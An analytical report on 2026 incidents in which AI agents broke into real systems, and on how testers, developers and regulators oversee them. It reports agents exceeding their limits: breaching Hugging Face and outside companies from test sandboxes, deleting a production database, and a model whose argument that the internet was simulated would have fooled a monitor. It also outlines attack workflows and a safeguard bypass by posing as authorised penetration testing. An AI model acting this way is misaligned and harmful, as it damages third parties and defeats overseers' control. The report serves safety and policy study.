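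These specialists are probably right that a better-run test would have prevented the attack. It could still be a turning point, because a preventable attack can show how powerful AI has become. Whyte also thought that the failure reflected worse on OpenAI because it was a familiar one, since companies already divide their networks and limit access in the expectation that individual controls will fail.

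### Did agents do anything technically new?

OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in a package server, but exploiting a zero-day doesn't require a new method. They then moved through Hugging Face's systems largely with stolen credentials, as human intruders do. *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach*, by the security consultancy Chertoff Group, concluded that the breach was new in its speed and autonomy but exploited familiar weaknesses.

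Criminals had also used AI to help develop zero-day exploits before July. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* said in May that the company had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thought it might have prevented this.

The attacks that followed show little sign of new methods. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents in Taiwan had run the intrusion from end to end and "invented nothing new to run it with". Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in November that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*.

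Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* compared three unrelated attackers and called their methods "additive, not transformative", because everything apart from the agents was ordinary. This conclusion suits Tenable, which sells tools for finding exposed systems, but Hultquist and several government agencies reached a similar one.

In the Taiwan case, the underlying model took part after someone, or the agents themselves, presented the operation as authorised penetration testing. Tenable identified this technique as novel, but the hackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case had told Claude much the same story.

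The cooperation among OpenAI's agents is a better candidate for something new. Hundreds of them divided up an intrusion over a message board they had set up themselves, whereas the Taiwan attackers ran up to eight agents at once. But the individual techniques OpenAI's agents used were still familiar, and their cooperation took place in a developer's test. None of the criminal cases involved cooperation on nearly that scale.

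### Did they act without human direction?

"Autonomous" can mean that nobody approved each step, that nobody chose the target, or that nobody wanted an attack. Only the developers' accidents fit the last meaning. Chertoff Group called the Hugging Face breach the first publicly documented compromise of an outside production system to happen without a person initiating it. That is a fair description of which breach was made public first, but models in Irregular's tests had been breaking into companies since April without anyone noticing.

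Agents had also done damage outside security tests without being told to. In April, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's entire production database and its backups to try to fix a credential problem, according to Chertoff Group.

People did more of the work in the attacks by criminals and spies. The table shows what people and AI each did in four cases, as far as Sysdig, Dream, Unit 42 and Google could tell.

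| Attack | What people did | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| JadePuffer ransomware, late June | Chose the victim and set up the attack servers | Collected credentials, corrected failed steps, encrypted and deleted data, wrote the ransom note |
| Taiwan's government, July | Chose the target and objective, assembled the agents and did some of the hacking | Mapped 21 systems, guessed passwords, looked for further targets |
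| A lone Chinese-speaking operator, reported in July | Broke into systems and took data by hand | Scanned the internet for vulnerable systems |
| The exploit_agent system, reported in November | Built and configured it | Compared software updates, found the flaws they fixed, wrote exploits and ran them |

#### Sysdig's ransomware case

Sysdig, a cloud security company, published the most detailed evidence. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what it calls the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from start to finish. The agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then attacked a separate database server. The agent ran more than 600 distinct pieces of code.

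The best evidence of the agent's autonomy is how it handled a failed login. It created an administrator account but couldn't log in to it. Within 31 seconds it had sent new code that deleted the account, used a different method to generate the password record and created the account again. The next login worked. An ordinary script can react just as quickly, but only to a failure its author foresaw. The agent's fix also matched the likely cause of the failure. Its code was full of comments explaining its choices, which people rarely write in commands they will use only once.

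Sysdig mentions planted text and a "jail" that held one of the stolen files, which suggests the first server was a decoy. This would explain why the company could record so much. Its account of the damage to the real victim is less direct because it comes from the commands the agent sent.

Michael Clark, who leads Sysdig's threat research, qualified the "end-to-end" claim himself. He told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim, pointed the agent at it and provided the servers (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). The agent also had an administrator's password for the database, and Sysdig doesn't know where it came from. If a person had stolen it, the agent skipped what may have been the hardest step. Expel, another security firm, took a calmer view in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026).

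#### Dream's Taiwan case

In August the Israeli security firm Dream described an attack by AI agents whose working files it had recovered. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) describes it as apparently the first fully autonomous hacking operation against a government. According to Tenable's summary, the agents started from one government website and used its public login information to find 21 connected systems. They guessed passwords from staff numbers, solved CAPTCHAs, and broke into 85 accounts. They also took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days.

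Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed AI-assisted attacks on government agencies in July. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the ministry described a mix of manual work and agents. Tenable overstated the ministry's account when it wrote that the ministry had confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack and attached Dream's figures to that confirmation. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, and in August no other firm had confirmed the link to China.

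The attack very probably happened, because the target's government acknowledged it. How much the agents did alone is less certain. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code-security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that a capable operator must have chosen the target and given the agents an objective.

#### Google's fully automated case

Google's case comes closest to removing people from the attack itself. Its researchers found an unprotected server running a system called exploit_agent. Kumari explains in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the system compared software from before and after a security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired and wrote an attack to use against organisations that hadn't installed it. It could then launch the attack automatically. Google said this was the first time it had seen an attacker automate both finding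 and exploiting vulnerabilities without human intervention.

The server also held data stolen from victims, according to Geekweek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi*, so this was more than a prototype. Geekweek described the whole process, including the theft, as automatic. That may be an overstatement, because Kumari describes the tools for exploring a victim's network as separate scripts that the operator could have used after a break-in. The system looked for known flaws that already had fixes, which is easier than finding a zero-day.

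In late August, Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42 had said that fully agentic attacks were not yet happening. Google's finding makes that out of date for the stage from patch to break-in. A person still had to build the system and choose what it watched. Google thought this operator was especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

### Did attacks become much faster or cheaper?

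AISI tracks the growth of AI models' hacking ability by estimating their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. If H is the starting horizon and d the doubling time in months, then after t months:

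horizon = H × 2^(t/d)

A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The test can't easily settle this because its tasks are nearly too easy for the models. No task is longer than 12 hours, and Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six longest even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. With no limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The tasks' lengths are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and estimated the rest.

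The earlier acceleration has better support. When AISI left out any one model, the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, using a similar method with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both groups found rapid growth that began well before the breaches of 2026.

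Steady growth can still have sudden effects. Suppose an attack would take an expert 90 minutes. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' horizon would go from 45 minutes to three hours in a little over nine months, and the attack could go from unreliable to routine in that time. Saxe's inflection point could be real in this sense, even if the trend in the models' ability didn't change in July.

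#### What attackers can get

Most attackers can use the best models only with safeguards in place, so it matters how far behind open-weight models are. When AISI ran its tests, it judged GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used in its investigation, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

If that gap held, a model at Mythos Preview's April level would have become available for anyone to download some time between August and November 2026. This projection is based on a few models and doesn't account for whether criminals had the computing power to run such a model for long attacks. But many of the known attacks didn't require a model that advanced. The lone operator in the table used a DeepSeek model with free software, and Tenable saw similar skill in all three attackers it compared,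 probably because they relied on the same freely available tools.

#### Measured speed and cost

Attackers got faster at particular tasks. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which a criminal who had got into a cloud system used an AI coding assistant to build and run a mass credential-theft campaign in under six hours. The FBI said that ARTEX, an open-source system of hacking agents, could take an attacker from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). A skilled person might sometimes be as fast, and neither figure comes with a human time on the same target for comparison.

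The effect of faster exploits depends on how quickly a company installs fixes. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reported that attackers could now turn a new fix into an attack within hours. Using the medians from Verizon's 2025 report, attacks begin on day five and a company installs the fix on day 32, so it is exposed for 27 days. If attacks begin at once, it is exposed for 32 days, an increase of about 19 per cent. A company that installs the fix in three days was not exposed before, but is now exposed for three days. Faster exploitation therefore removes much of the advantage of companies that install fixes quickly, while the slowest companies were already in serious danger.

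Cost is harder to establish. Clark said that the skill needed for ransomware had dropped to the price of running an agent, which was close to zero for an attacker using stolen access to a model. His case fits the claim that agents can replace some expertise, but he didn't publish a price for the attack, and one successful case doesn't show what an attacker would spend on failures. As of July, Sysdig hadn't seen JadePuffer attack anyone else, which is a little surprising if such attacks cost almost nothing. Sysdig later reported that the same attacker had deployed ransomware built to destroy AI models.

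### Did real attackers do more harm?

AI agents had helped real attackers well before July. The security firm Trend Micro used leaked conversations to trace break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An agent supported the attackers at every stage, and in some cases they stole data. The question for the rest of 2026 is whether such attacks became more common or more damaging.

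The best evidence that the breaches of 2026 were a turning point comes from government agencies, which have no security products to sell. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported statements from three countries in the same week of November. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. Some of these attacks had interrupted online services, and others had given attackers a foothold for further attacks. Italy's national response team said it had observed AI agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours.

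Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, though none caused a major disruption. The Swiss agency said the cases marked a shift in the threat.

The FBI had warned earlier that month that criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August against targets including banks, energy companies and healthcare providers, according to ETV Bharat. India's response team warned that AI-assisted attacks had abused trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, The Hacker News reported in *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

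Five governments described similar attacks within weeks, which is much stronger evidence than a vendor's single case. At least the Italian and Swiss agencies reported cases from their own countries, so they weren't all repeating the same story. Attackers' use of agents probably rose in the autumn. The agencies also agreed that the weaknesses were old, such as passwords left in public code and systems that require no login. Teruel's forecast has held up well so far.

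None of this measures the rise, however. All five Swiss cases came to light within days, and the victims came forward voluntarily. A company is more likely to report a break-in than a failed attempt it may not have noticed, so four out of five isn't a success rate. Publicity about agents may also have led investigators to look for them in attacks they would previously have attributed to people. The Swiss agency said the number of freely available AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October, but that doesn't show how often attackers use them.

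Large numbers can mislead in the same way. The FBI said that attackers had used ARTEX in the October compromise of the software supplier ConnectWise, and had tried to log in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 customers. That figure counts every customer the attackers tried, whether or not the logins succeeded. Much of the attack's reach also came from breaking into a supplier with many customers, which would have helped a human attacker too. Taiwan counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on its key infrastructure in 2025, so a serious intrusion by AI agents would not visibly change the total.

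#### What the surveys and breach statistics can show

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covered a survey by the security firm Semperis of 1,200 IT and security staff in nine countries. The 84% is the share of surveyed victims who said that attackers had used AI, not the share of all attacks. Victims can usually see what an attacker did to their systems but not what software the attacker used, and some may have guessed from a well-written email. The figure also doesn't show whether AI made any difference, because an attacker might use AI in an attack that would have succeeded anyway.

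Breach reports based on investigated cases, such as Verizon's, are better for measuring how attackers get in. They cover a period that ended before publication, so the 2026 edition can't show what happened after July. Even with a later edition, it would be hard to isolate the effect of AI. Suppose a country has 100 serious breaches one year, 10 of them AI-assisted, and 100 the next, 60 of them AI-assisted because criminals switched tools. AI-assisted breaches have risen sixfold, but the total harm may not have changed.

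A better test would compare similar organisations over time and include what the breaches cost them. If AI were adding attacks, the number of attacks should rise fastest among organisations with the old weaknesses that agents look for. If AI were mainly replacing human work, the number would stay about the same while attackers' costs fell.

Agents may also change how much damage a successful attack does, which a count of breaches wouldn't measure. In Sysdig's case, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note also appears as an example in programmers' documentation. Sysdig couldn't tell whether the attacker controlled the address or the model had reproduced it from its training data. If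 the model had reproduced it, the attacker had no way to collect the ransom.

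## Who checks the firms that check AI developers?

AI developers do most of the checking, and they are also the firms' clients. A developer decides which outsiders see an unreleased model, what they may examine and, often, what they may publish. After the breaches of summer 2026, developers and government agencies wrote stricter rules for testing, but many of those rules are voluntary.

### Who pays and who grants access

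A testing firm like Irregular depends on a few developers for most of its revenue. METR has less need for fees, but it still needs developers to give it access. In August, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

That hasn't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, and wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic kept giving METR access. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn. This shows that a developer can tolerate criticism, but METR is well known, and people would notice if Anthropic stopped working with it. A developer could drop a small testing firm after an unwelcome result and attract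 much less attention.

Testers' dependence on AI developers has had at least a modest effect. METR and Redwood said that worries about future access had influenced some of their drafting on the Hugging Face case. It is possible, but not established, that a tester has changed a result to keep a client.

### Who decides what to publish

There is firm evidence that developers limit what outsiders publish. OpenAI removed material from METR and Redwood's report. METR says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could also approve which non-public evidence went into the May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*.

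One partial remedy is to show the reviewer the uncut version and let it comment on the cuts. Anthropic did this with its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) discussed the redactions in its public review. Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but they could read an outsider's opinion of them.

A developer can also offer a limited review in place of the evidence. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complains that OpenAI answered his questions about the July incidents without releasing the logs he had asked for. OpenAI had pointed him to METR and Redwood's work and to its own reports and Black Hat talk. It had a fair reason to withhold the raw logs, which might contain exploits and stolen credentials, but Casar had to rely on an outside report whose scope OpenAI had limited.

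### One fault, four developers

Reliance on a shared tester did the clearest harm in 2026, because Irregular's open connection let models from four developers reach the internet. The problem also began earlier than the first disclosures suggested. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Irregular had also built the test in which this happened, so its tests had been reaching the internet about six months before Anthropic found the problem.

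When developers share a testing firm, a tester's mistake is less likely to affect at least one of them but more likely to affect them all. Suppose each testing firm has a 10 per cent chance of making such a mistake in a year. If four developers use four separate firms, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one developer is affected and a 0.01 per cent chance that all four are. If they share one firm, both figures are 10 per cent.

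When developers share a tester, any one of them can also catch a fault on behalf of the others, as one did in July. But for months before that, none of the four did. Anthropic admitted that its security work before the summer had mainly overlooked outside tests, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test records after tests had run.

### Advice and products from the same firm

CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack and soon afterwards launched a product for controlling agents. Irregular has a similar mix of roles. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes a company that tests models for developers and also builds "the defensive systems that will secure the next generation of AI". Such a firm benefits both when models look dangerous and when its clients are happy, so it's hard to predict the direction of any bias.

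The documented overlap between advice and sales could bias the advice, although this has not been established. Outsiders would struggle to detect any bias because OpenAI hasn't said which of its security changes CrowdStrike suggested. American law addresses a similar problem in accounting by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, although those companies still pay for their own audits.

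Developers also support some of the research on how outsiders should get access to AI models. Google backed *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI. Google's support doesn't discredit the work, but the company has an interest in how much access the framework recommends.

### The case for working on the developers' terms

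The best defence of the arrangement is that outsiders could examine little without the developers' cooperation. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards and hand over its recorded reasoning. When METR and Redwood pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them more, which a company fighting a subpoena might not have done.

Confidentiality can also protect people. An agent's records may contain stolen passwords, customers' data or a working exploit, and naming a company with weak security invites other attackers.

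Firms that check AI developers are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Developers are therefore prudent to limit what METR can take away.

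These are good reasons to withhold some details, but developers can publish more than they usually do. Anthropic released the transcript of Mythos 5's PyPI attack so that others could build on its analysis. Confidentiality also does not justify limiting which questions an investigator may answer.

### What the developers changed

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside tests within weeks. It would look at how it approves internet access and weaker safeguards, how testers should handle credentials, when they must stop a test and how they report incidents. The list covered the right subjects but set no requirements.

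Anthropic went further and paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. By 31 August, it had resumed the evaluations under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices.

| Practice | What the tester should do | Problem it addresses |
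|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Allow no internet access by default, permit a connection only to the model itself, and check this before every evaluation | Irregular's open connection |
| Trial escape | Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, offline and under close supervision | Unknown flaws like the one OpenAI's agents found in the package server |
| Solvable tasks | Confirm that the model can complete the challenge in principle | Agents that look elsewhere when a target is offline or a task is impossible |
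| Clear scope | State the permitted targets and actions, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it there is none | Models that took the real internet for a simulation |
| Live monitoring | Follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it leaves the permitted scope | Break-ins that nobody noticed for months |

The isolation rule alone would have prevented the Irregular breaches. The other practices matter more when a test needs internet access. Anthropic will still consider allowing that access if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

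Monitoring may be less dependable than it sounds. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that the internet was simulated.

These are one developer's rules for its own contractors. A tester with several clients could have to follow several sets of rules, so a shared standard would help. Irregular promised in August to publish an open white paper on running such tests safely, including when to allow internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. By early December, Irregular apparently still hadn't published it.

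Irregular said it would agree each test's setup with the client in writing, check fictional names again before each run, review more of the models' behaviour by hand and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. These changes address causes of the breaches, but only Irregular and its clients can see whether it has made them.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. METR's shorter visits suggest this could be useful. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and another three-week exercise, with a Redwood employee, tested OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A developer would find it harder to select the evidence that an embedded evaluator sees. But the developer can withdraw its invitation, and someone embedded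 at Anthropic wouldn't automatically see how Irregular had set up its machines.

### METR's proposal for finding root causes

A week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that developers log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

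Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then try to explain the behaviour, asking whether particular training had rewarded it, whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

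To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, it also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. All this could take months, so METR would also allow investigators to conduct narrower inquiries and publish the basic facts sooner.

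Anthropic's work shows why investigators need to run the models. In July, after reading what its models had written, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real companies because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it regretted making such strong claims based on the models' statements.

Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 partway through the PyPI attack and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's stated belief therefore explains much less of its behaviour than Anthropic first thought.

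Anthropic's internal research model had originally stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. In most reruns it continued, so the original outcome may have been luck. Google's claim that Gemini's three attacks ended because its safety checks worked would need the same kind of testing.

Anthropic then built a simulated test with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is an improvement if it carries over to live systems, but Anthropic was cautious about this because the models' output described the test as simulated.

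METR is due to check this work. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and covers records from outside the dates of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information. Before the inquiry had properly begun, Anthropic found the January break-in, which its first search had missed, while gathering records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

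METR has an interest in its own proposal, which would create work for organisations like it, and part of the $71 million is meant for investigating incidents. But Anthropic's change of mind supports METR's request to run the models, whoever does the investigating.

### The comparison with air accidents

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want the United States to go beyond voluntary inquiries. They argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they proposed a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board.

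Congress charges the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations. It doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate, and the airline doesn't choose the questions.

Arnold and Llerena also point to the NTSB's access to evidence. The agency can issue subpoenas, speak to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. METR and Redwood could not compel OpenAI to provide evidence. The NTSB also reaches and issues its own findings, whereas OpenAI could cut material from METR and Redwood's findings.

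Arnold and Llerena propose limiting the burden on developers by having an agency investigate only when an incident meets clear conditions, and confining the investigation to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information. This answers much of the case for secrecy, because investigators could examine sensitive records without publishing them. The agency would still need people who understand the models, and Arnold and Llerena suggest bringing in groups such as METR.

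An AI inquiry could have one advantage over an air-crash investigation. Investigators can rerun the model many times from the moment before it attacked, changing the conditions slightly each time, as long as the developer has kept the model and its test environment.

The comparison is weaker on which events to investigate. A plane crash is obvious, while several of the 2026 break-ins went unnoticed for months. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and healthcare collect data on near-misses as well as accidents, which lets analysts look for patterns. An AI board that waited for a spectacular breach would have ignored the agents' message board that OpenAI staff saw in May.

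A coalition of AI policy and research leaders asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, with help from outside auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

### Would audit rules have covered the Irregular incidents?

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks explicit or implicit limits set by its operator.

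The Irregular breaches fit this definition well. Nobody told the models to attack real companies, and the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness that people had introduced by mistake. Irregular is part of the intended audience because it evaluates agents. To follow the agencies' advice, it would have had to restrict network access to a short approved list, which would have kept the models away from the real companies.

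The practices also call for independent outside auditors and evaluators to assess an organisation's controls and monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under the practices, organisations should preserve models and test environments as far as an investigation needs them, report incidents and near-misses to the government and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. All of this is voluntary, apart from existing legal duties, which the document reminds organisations to meet.

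It also offers little to the companies that agents attack. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objects that none of the organisations affected in 2026 was training or evaluating such an agent when it was hit. He says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there. His recommendations centre on tracking agents' identities and logs, which is close to his firm's business. But his point about victims is sound, because a company can't change its stolen passwords if nobody tells it they were stolen.

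Compulsory audits could be a stronger check if they covered the machines on which security firms test models. In July, Reuters (2026) reported that six House members from both parties had proposed a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors the Commerce Department would accredit. An audit of Claude or Gemini under that bill would not necessarily have covered the machines on which Irregular tested them.

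The same question applies to state measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, and to the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. To catch a fault like Irregular's, an auditor must examine contractors' test environments or the records of what models did there. Anthropic held records that revealed the problem, so an audit of the developer alone could have found it by searching them.

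The definition of independence matters as much as the scope. A rule that only stopped auditors from owning shares in a developer would still let a firm audit models it had helped to train, as Irregular now does for some clients. A stricter rule would also cover recent paid work and products for sale, but it might leave few eligible firms with enough expertise to do the audits.

### Who is legally liable?

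No lawsuit or prosecution over the Irregular incidents was publicly known when Martin asked about them in early August. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not say whether any victim was considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them about possible computer misuse offences.

Criminal charges look difficult to bring because the main American computer crime law generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation. A model can't be a defendant, and there is no sign that anyone at Irregular or the developers meant to break into these companies.

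A claim for negligence wouldn't require intent. A victim would have to show that Irregular or the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a loss the law recognises. Irregular has admitted human error, and Anthropic has said it relied largely on a single layer of defence. According to Anthropic's September account, Opus 4.7 also did some damage by downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

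The defendants could argue that the victim's own security was poor, which might reduce the damages. They could also dispute which of them should pay, since Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies. Their contracts may settle that question, but neither company has published the terms, and a contract between them wouldn't normally stop a victim from suing either one.
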